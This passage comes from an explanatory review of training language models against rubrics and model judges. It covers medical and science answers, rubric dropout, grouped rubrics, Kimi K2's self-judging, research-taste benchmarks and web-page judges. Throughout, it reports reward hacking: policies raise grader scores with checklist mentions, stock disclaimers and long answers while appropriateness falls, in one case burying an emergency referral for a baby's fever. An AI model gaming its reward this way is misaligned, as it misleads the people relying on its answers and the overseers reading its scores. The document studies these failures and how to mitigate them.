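Testing the graders' agreement with human experts would have shown only a slight sign of this. On answers from older GPT-4 models that medical experts had labeled, the weak grader scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 on macro-F1 (an average of accuracy measures for passes and fails, where 100 is perfect). The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong grader. Some of the credits that the strong grader gave and the panel rejected may therefore be the panel's mistakes, even though all three members had to agree.

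Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

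The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the answers it would give if it could see the rubric. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the grader's scores were still rising at or near the end. Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. This makes it a useful guide to when to stop training, but it can't show that the rubric itself is poor, because it measures progress toward the answers that a given rubric produces.

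### When the rubric leaves things out

Accurate grading did not make the final answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

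| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These criteria are among the easiest to satisfy, since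 the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, versions that met more of the "include" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The policy seems to have made more errors along with more statements, which is still bad for a patient reading the answer.

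However, the judges without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for judging medical answers, but they favour the untrained model. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. On those prompts, the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model in about 57% of cases where both kinds of judging produced a winner.

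Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their reference judges are models and may share faults with the graders. They ran each configuration once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. Their explanation rests on correlations, because they did not retrain the policy with more weight on the "avoid" criteria.

Better grading still helps with this second failure. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 points under the weak grader and 0.31 under the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

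### An answer about a baby's fever

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar failure in clinical consultation, with three training runs for each method. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and its training rubrics again came from RubricHub. The researchers scored answers on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score under each conversation's detailed rubric, which resembles the training reward. *Appropriateness* is the score under separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

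Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

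| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice lowers the score about as much as a paraphrase raises it, and naming one more checklist item raises it several times as much. This test needs only a judge and some edited answers, so developers could run it on any rubric before spending money on training.

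The size of the loss depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main figures, found a 28-point fall in appropriateness, while a judge from the same family as the training grader found an 8-point fall. On HealthBench criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with each other (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), though it does worse on whether an answer is suitably detailed or simple. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judges from different families preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the medical pairs they decided.

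In science, those two judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave more weight to completeness. When judges differ this much about the same answers, "overall quality" depends on how each judge weighs qualities such as completeness and focus, and a more accurate grader would not resolve the disagreement.

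### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, the method removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria and computes the reward from the rest. Every answer to the same prompt loses the same criteria, so the scores within a group remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead. On average, the method leaves the direction of training unchanged before the final scaling of rewards, but it adds noise, and the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

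They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to new prompts every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions with rubrics, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with trained reward models.

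Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the best score during training hardly changed in medicine (31.2% without dropout, 31.5% with it) and rose by only about two points in science. Stopping the medical run without dropout at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout. Dropout slows the decline, which helps when a strong judge is too expensive to use for finding the peak, but the science score still fell by more than 16 points with it.

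Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, and independent dropout usually leaves at least one copy in place. If three criteria are equivalent and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the reported comparisons, it outperformed independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

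These gains are close in size to the differences between repeated runs. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical model. Independent dropout at 50% scored 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the largest gain reported in medicine disappeared in the second run. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger, but each comes from a single run.

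Dropout also keeps bad criteria. One medical prompt asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of the 16 criteria in its rubric require a brief answer that keeps to the age range, while others require a numbered list of three anatomical factors, a section headed "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". No random selection of these criteria describes a good answer to a parent who wants to know the age.

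### Criteria from excellent answers

A rubric can also fail by giving the same score to a great answer and a merely good one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best answers do the most damage. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the ideal policy is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / k)

where a smaller k lets the policy move further from its starting point. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.2. The tenth of answers with the highest rewards then receives about 40% of the probability, and the tenth with the lowest receives 0.4%. Putting the worst answers in the wrong order hardly matters, but putting the best in the wrong order can ruin the result.

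Their method therefore builds rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt. It then compares the two highest-scoring answers in a pool and adds or refines criteria to capture what distinguishes them. It repeats this with the new top two. In one medical case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

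The table shows health results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training. "Great" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "good" ones from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The diverse pool contained 16 answers from several leading models.

| Rubric based on | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
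| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rates are against a stronger version of the same model. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates partly measure how well training transmits GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement to isolate the effect of the rubrics. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of quality because physicians wrote the criteria.

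Even the improved rubrics had trouble comparing strong answers. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined ones agreed 49.2% of the time. These figures count ties as errors, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing, but a tie gives the policy nothing to learn from. In longer training, policies trained with the refined rubrics still declined, but much later.

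The method also does little about the shortage of "avoid" criteria. New penalties and prohibitions made up only 6.6% of the changes to the medical rubrics, and comparisons of good answers produced more of them than comparisons of great ones. This makes sense because two great answers seldom contain the faults that a rubric should prohibit.

### Balancing the qualities in a rubric

If most criteria concern content, a policy can raise its total score without meeting the few that concern brevity. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed this while training Qwen3-4B on chat prompts. The total rubric score kept rising while the score on the conciseness criteria steadily fell. The rubrics included conciseness but gave it too little weight to affect the result.

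Their remedy is to sort the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and have answers compete on each one separately. For each dimension, the method subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same spread. It then averages the results:

dimension advantage = (answer's score on the dimension − group average) / group standard deviation

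The invented example below has nine equally weighted criteria for content and one for conciseness.

| Answer | Content criteria met | Concise? | Ordinary total | Plain average of the two dimensions | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | No | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| B | 7 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| C | 5 | No | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| D | 0 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.28 |

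The ordinary total ranks A first, although A is long-winded as well as complete. A plain average ranks B first but scores A no higher than D, which is short and useless. Rescaling keeps B first and puts A above D, though it still wrongly ranks D above C. In the real chat experiment, the plain average scored lower on Arena-Hard than the ordinary total (64.8 against 67.4) because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

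The next table gives average test scores over steps 400 to 600, with the better of two dropout rates for comparison.

| Benchmark | Ordinary total | Rubric dropout | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

On chat and science, balancing did better than dropout and, unlike dropout in the earlier experiments, raised the best score reached during training by several points. The two methods did about the same in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. Xia and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The HealthBench score mainly measures coverage, so the medical result doesn't show whether answers became more appropriate. Chat answers became shorter, averaging 4,496 instead of 5,180 by the last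 step.

Balancing can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions. To reward such qualities, Xia and colleagues add the score of a reward model trained on human preferences, after subtracting the part that the rubric's dimensions already predict. On chat, the ordinary rubric scored 67.4, the preference model alone scored 77.1, and the combination scored 79.6. They didn't test the combination in medicine or science because no suitable preference model was readily available, so it is unknown whether a general preference model would detect problems such as a buried referral.

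### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets good advice about fluids make up for a missed emergency, just as easy criteria made up for a broken function in the string example. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

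reward = weight of groups in which every criterion holds / total weight

The model then rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The policy now gains less from mentioning an item in isolation. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy independently meets the first 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Improving on the third earns only 18% of what it would earn if the other two were always met. Naming an item without discussing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points but raises the grouped reward by only 2.2, and adding an unnecessary test now lowers the grouped reward by 5.8 points.

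The researchers compared it with simpler changes, using the same policy and medical prompts.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One judge's score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
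| Ordinary sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus one criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it. Changing how the criteria combine recovered up to 11 of the 28 points. In medicine, ProRubric's elaborate regrouping of the criteria did no better than having a judge read the checklist and give one score, the implicit aggregation that had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In science, appropriateness had fallen by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of them, while the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

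The paper presents its results as correcting Mahmoud and colleagues, who had blamed incomplete rubrics, but its figures support both explanations. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay within scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8 points without changing how the scores were summed. Combining that criterion with ProRubric recovered 17 points. The criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so the improvement partly reflects training on the test, but the resemblance also means that somebody could have written the criterion from the start.

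None of these policies regained the untrained model's appropriateness. The untrained model does well on that measure because its answers are short and cautious, which also lowers its coverage. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with the untrained model's 3,000, because its reward is summed across groups and extra material can still raise it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model helped more. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. Training on the ordinary sum required a stronger penalty to reach 49.3 on appropriateness, and coverage was then only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

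The best medical results came from fine-tuning the same model to imitate answers published by RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric, rather than training it to maximise a rubric score. The fine-tuned model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. However, it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test built from medical exam questions. The comparison is also uneven, because the published answers may have been better than any the policy could write itself. Still, the result fits Shum and colleagues' finding with code that a score that works well for selecting answers can do harm as a reward.

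## Whether skill at checkable tasks improves subjective judgment

A model judge that grades stories or medical advice can make the same mistake thousands of times without anyone noticing, because there is no answer key to check its grades against. Mathematics and coding problems often have one, so a program can catch the error when a judge ranks a wrong solution above a right one, and developers can train the judge to avoid it. Some developers hope that this training will also make the judge better at grading work that nobody can check.

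Skill at checkable tasks plausibly improves some parts of subjective judgment. A judge of proofs has to notice contradictions and see past a confident tone, which would also help with judging cover letters. But no answer key specifies how much focus to give up for completeness, and two leading judges of the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* apparently disagreed about that tradeoff.

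### Kimi K2 as its own judge

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a training method that relies on the hope that skill at checkable tasks improves subjective judgment. Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judges its own outputs on tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing.

The team first trains K2 on preference data so that it can act as a judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. The core rubrics describe what the company generally wants from its assistant, such as succinct answers that still cover what the user wanted. The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and one bars answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The company's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.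 Unless the team makes a criterion mandatory, K2 may weigh it against its own priors about what makes a good answer, so the verdict is partly holistic.

For each prompt, training then minimises the average over the answers of

(r − r̄ − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, and τ is a constant that limits how far the policy moves. The expression reaches zero when the answer's probability has changed by a factor of exp((r − r̄)/τ). If τ is 0.5, an answer that scores 0.25 above average should become about 1.65 times as likely. A judge with a weakness for flowery prose would therefore make flowery answers more likely. The policy may share that weakness, since both roles started from the same model.

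As a safeguard, the team keeps updating the judge during training, using K2's outputs on prompts with checkable answers. If the judge favors a wrong solution to an integral, the mistake can be caught with the answer key. The team writes that this process "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data".

Updating the judge on current outputs has a clear advantage over leaving it fixed. Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimisation mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and K2's judge is continually trained on the current policy's outputs. But these updates use the policy's mathematics and code, not its stories. If the stories drift toward a mannerism that the judge happens to score highly, there is no answer key that could be used to detect the drift.

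The team credits the whole method with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but its account of the method doesn't compare the updated judge with one that stopped updating. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between answers from unnamed models, but this ranking doesn't show whether updating the judge helped. The same training also capped the length of answers, mixed in hand-picked examples of good work, and began with more random sampling, which the team considers crucial for creative writing. Any of these could have improved the stories. To isolate the effect of updating, the team would have to train two copies of K2, freeze the judge in one, and ask readers to compare the results blind.

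Paul and colleagues' code reward models come closer to a controlled test. Training them to recognise correct code slightly improved their ranking of code by readability, and training on a mixture that included readability improved it much more. But these were fixed reward models for code, so the result may not carry over to a judge that developers keep updating as the policy changes.

### Predicting which proposals researchers prefer

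Choosing a research project is a subjective judgment in a field where models already have strong technical skills. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI developer Anthropic.

The study began with 93 proposals written by people. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

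The researchers' first opinions hardly agreed. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two people in the other discussion pair, so agreement couldn't rise merely because discussion partners had persuaded each other.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
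| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only when a researcher still felt strongly afterwards, and the 68% figure for those cases comes from just 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues suggest that discussion removes errors such as misreading, and their transcripts give some support. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But more careful reading would not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability.

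Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left fewer than 20 pairs. The researchers therefore also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave a final set of 92 pairs. To estimate how well people do on this set, they took a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the labels 77% of the time. When the same person had scored both proposals, it matched 83% of the time, but only 50 pairs could be checked this way.

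The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. That may be partly luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5's rise from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest is some evidence of skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general agentic benchmarks. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking is unreliable.

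The models struggled partly because they favoured the proposal that best answered the question it was written for. This habit is useful in other tasks, but their instructions told them not to focus on it here. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. When the researchers showed models examples of past preferences, the models often looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of assessing the proposals. This shortcut might raise a model's score without improving its judgment.

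The way the proposals were made may also have put model judges at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote many candidates, and model graders picked the better ones over several rounds. This filtering would have removed many of the differences that a model can detect, so a larger share of the remaining ones would be differences that only people notice.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the human figure relies on discussion, which the models didn't have. One researcher accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of people after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that the people or the models had time to form a considered opinion. The test therefore compares models with fairly quick expert impressions, which might change if the experts had a day to read.

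In the same exchange, the researcher said it was uncertain whether good taste in research with clear metrics would carry over to research without them. Models already do well at research with clear metrics. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

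Impressions of the newest models also suggest that a model can have strong technical skill but poor judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but is poor at working out what a user wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Neither source shows how training on checkable tasks affected these models' judgment, because each looks only at finished models.

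### Letting the outcome decide

If experts disagree about which choice is better, researchers can wait to see which one works. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *The Tasteful Agent* to records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. They look for points where an agent could have gone in two directions and ask a model to choose one without seeing what happened next.

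Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that begin in equivalent ways and then diverge, with one succeeding and the other failing. The correct answer is

y = the direction i (1 or 2) with the higher U(Eᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the evidence from the attempt that took direction i, such as test results, and U turns that evidence into a single number. A model's taste score is the share of forks on which it picks y. Other forks come from a single attempt in which the agent went one way, failed, and then finished the task by going another. Here y is the direction that worked in the end.

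Pan and colleagues define good taste as choosing the direction with the higher *expected* outcome, but the formula uses only the actual outcome, and a good decision can still turn out badly. Suppose one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. Among pairs with one success and one failure, the better direction is the successful one in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of cases. A perfect judge would therefore be marked wrong on 31% of these pairs.

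The researchers reduced this problem by discarding most forks. A language model proposed 4,657 of them, from 2,677 coding attempts and 1,132 research runs. The researchers dropped a question as too easy if other models all answered it correctly from the wording of the two options alone. They kept a remaining question only if those same models all agreed with its label after reading the full record, including the outcome. That left 502 questions, 390 about software and 112 about research.

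Two people reviewed 100 of the questions. After reading summaries of what happened, they agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference. This is good evidence that the labels match the records. It doesn't show that the better direction was foreseeable, because the reviewers already knew the outcomes.

Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in each order, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 59.7% with software and research weighted equally. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

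Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. Averaged over 14 models, it was highest, at 62.3%, when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork and careful reading was enough. It was 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the choice required foresight because the answer became clear only after substantial further work. Some of those later outcomes may have been impossible to predict, in which case the low score is weak evidence of poor taste.

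Skill at checkable tasks only loosely predicted how well models made these choices. Across 11 models, scores on SWE-bench Verified correlated at 0.63 with overall scores on the forks and at 0.37 with scores on the software forks alone. With so few models, 0.37 is not clearly different from zero. These correlations are some evidence that the forks measure something other than general coding ability, but they can't show whether training on checkable tasks improves the choices.

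### Training a model to choose

Pan and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to choose better. They gave one copy of the model a description of the right direction and had it write out its reasoning. They gave a second copy only what was known at the fork and trained it to bring its word probabilities closer to those of the first. The researchers preferred this to training on the answers alone because they thought the model would memorise them.

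On software tasks it had never seen, the trained model answered 47.9% of questions correctly in both orders, up from 30.0% before training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9% on the same questions. The gain is large for a small training set, but the model may have learned to pick the obvious option less often rather than learned foresight. Before training, its average accuracy in a single order was 42.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. About two thirds of the software forks are cases where an agent took the wrong direction first, so a model that picks the most natural next step will often be wrong. Picking that step less often would also improve accuracy on new tasks.

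The researchers also gave the model's choices to an agent as advice on 41 new tasks. The agent solved 14.6% of them without advice, 33.7% with the trained model's advice, and 39.0% with advice that was always right. But the forks came from earlier attempts at those same tasks, so the advice also revealed where those attempts had gone wrong and gave two options, one of which had worked. The researchers did not compare this with advice from the untrained model. The trained model made many wrong choices, yet its advice provided 78% of the benefit of perfect advice, which suggests that knowing where the forks were may have accounted for much of the improvement.

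### Foresight about a metric

In these experiments, the better direction is the one that passes the tests or gets the higher experimental score. A direction that leads to ugly code therefore beats one that leads to elegant code if only the ugly code passes, and the two tie if both pass. One can object that choosing the better direction requires predicting a score, while taste includes knowing which metrics matter. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction about safety research, arguing that AI systems can take over tasks where the aim is to raise a number, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why.

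The best reply starts from an example Pan and colleagues use to explain their definition. Clean code and hasty code may pass the same tests today, but clean code makes every later change easier. On this view, good taste has consequences, and the way to fix a narrow metric is to track the work for longer. If tracking continued until another engineer had to extend the code, the outcome would include maintainability. Judging by outcomes also avoids relying on experts whose first impressions agree only about half the time.

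This reply is convincing for maintainability, although the experiments don't test it because the records end when the task does. It is weaker for choosing research problems. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues transcribed, later results could in principle settle disagreements about how well a technique would work, but not about how to weigh novelty against tractability. Someone has to choose U before any outcome can count as better, and that choice is already part of the judgment.

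Other tests of research judgment suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but fixes the problem in advance and measures only the other two. In each of eight tasks, a model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Its score is a ratio of computing costs:

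experimental taste = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed to reach the same result

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need about 17 hours on a processor to reach a result that took an expert 40. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores on this measure have doubled about every three months. When progress is measured by the quality of the final result, the doubling time is 14.6 months. The two rates can differ if an expert's last hours of computing bring little improvement, because a slightly better model then reaches the same result much sooner.

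Models are less impressive when they have to choose the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is the closest to a direct comparison of study design and question choice, though it covers only one field and one scholar's work.

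Researchers have also looked for an outcome that measures how well a research problem was chosen. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Leading models predicted this rate poorly, but the project's researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy. Fashionable topics can attract citations for reasons unrelated to quality. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This comparison counts an excellent idea as a miss if nobody published it that year, so training against it would reward a model for predicting what researchers will do, even when the work is not worth doing.

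## Web pages scored by screenshots and by use

A web page has to work and look right. A program can click a button and check that a menu opens, but there is no comparable check for whether the colours go together. Training a model to build web pages can therefore show which quality a proxy captures and what happens to the other.

### A checklist for code and screenshots

*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, describes two judges for web pages. The *static judge* reads a page's source code and looks at screenshots of the opening view, the full page, and the page with its hidden tabs and menus expanded. It scores the page from 0 to 10 on each item of a task-specific checklist. The team tested it on 671 tasks, using pages from eight models.

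The checklists average 25.9 items. Function accounts for 37.7% of the items, content for 19.0%, visual style for 13.3%, layout for 12.9%, user experience for 9.3% and technical matters for 7.2%. An average checklist has about ten items on function and seven on visual style and layout combined. If all items count equally, a page that earned nothing for style or layout could still score about 74%.

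Human annotators agreed with each other more often when they used a checklist, partly because they became less likely to favour an impressive page that didn't work. But the checklist may also make them give looks less weight than an ordinary visitor would.

### Ranking models and judging single pages

The team compared the static judge's verdicts with people's in two ways. Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the eight models matched people's, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. Agreement on single comparisons is the share of 15,698 head-to-head page comparisons in which the judge and people gave the same verdict. The pair counts in the table are calculated from a second rank correlation that the team reports.

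| Judge model and instructions | Spearman correlation | Pairs of models in the same order as people's | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 36.1% |

Ties almost certainly lowered the agreement figures of 34% to 41%. If every comparison had a winner, those figures would be worse than chance, and a judge that bad could hardly have ranked the models so well. The team doesn't explain how it counted ties, but a judge that combines about 26 scores will rarely produce an exact tie, so each tie that people declared may have counted as a disagreement. For example, if people called 40% of the comparisons ties, a judge that never did so could agree with them on 60% at most, and 40% agreement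 would mean it was right on two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner.

In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared 100 pairs of web pages. They agreed with each other 65.0% of the time with ties included and 91.3% without them. With ties included, the experts' verdicts matched those of the users who had requested the pages only 53.0% of the time. The static judge's figures are still low, but they are less alarming given how often people disagreed.

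Rankings are easier to get right because errors average out over many tasks. If a judge favours the better model's page only 55% of the time, it still has a more than 99% chance of putting that model ahead over 671 tasks. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer match for its own automated judge. The judge's ranking of ten models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on Design Arena, a public site where people vote on designs. Yet when ten people compared 200 pairs of pages, they agreed with each other only 68.7% of the time.

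Training can't rely on this averaging as much. The judge has to compare pages that the policy wrote for the same request, which usually differ less than pages from different models. Random errors partly cancel over many updates and mainly slow training down, but errors that always favour the same feature, such as long code, accumulate. A ranking of models may not reveal such an error, because the better models may also write longer code.

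In Li and colleagues' main test, GPT-4.1 matched the expert labels 70.3% of the time when it compared two pages directly, but only 60.9% of the time when it scored each page alone. Human annotators matched them 84.6% of the time. The lower accuracy of separate scoring matters for group-relative training, which normally scores each output alone.

Filtering training examples is less demanding, since the accepted examples only need to be good on average. When the Qwen team tested models as judges of whole software projects, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project for a task 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the projects that DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted had a slightly higher average test score, 0.611 against 0.595.

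### A judge that uses the page

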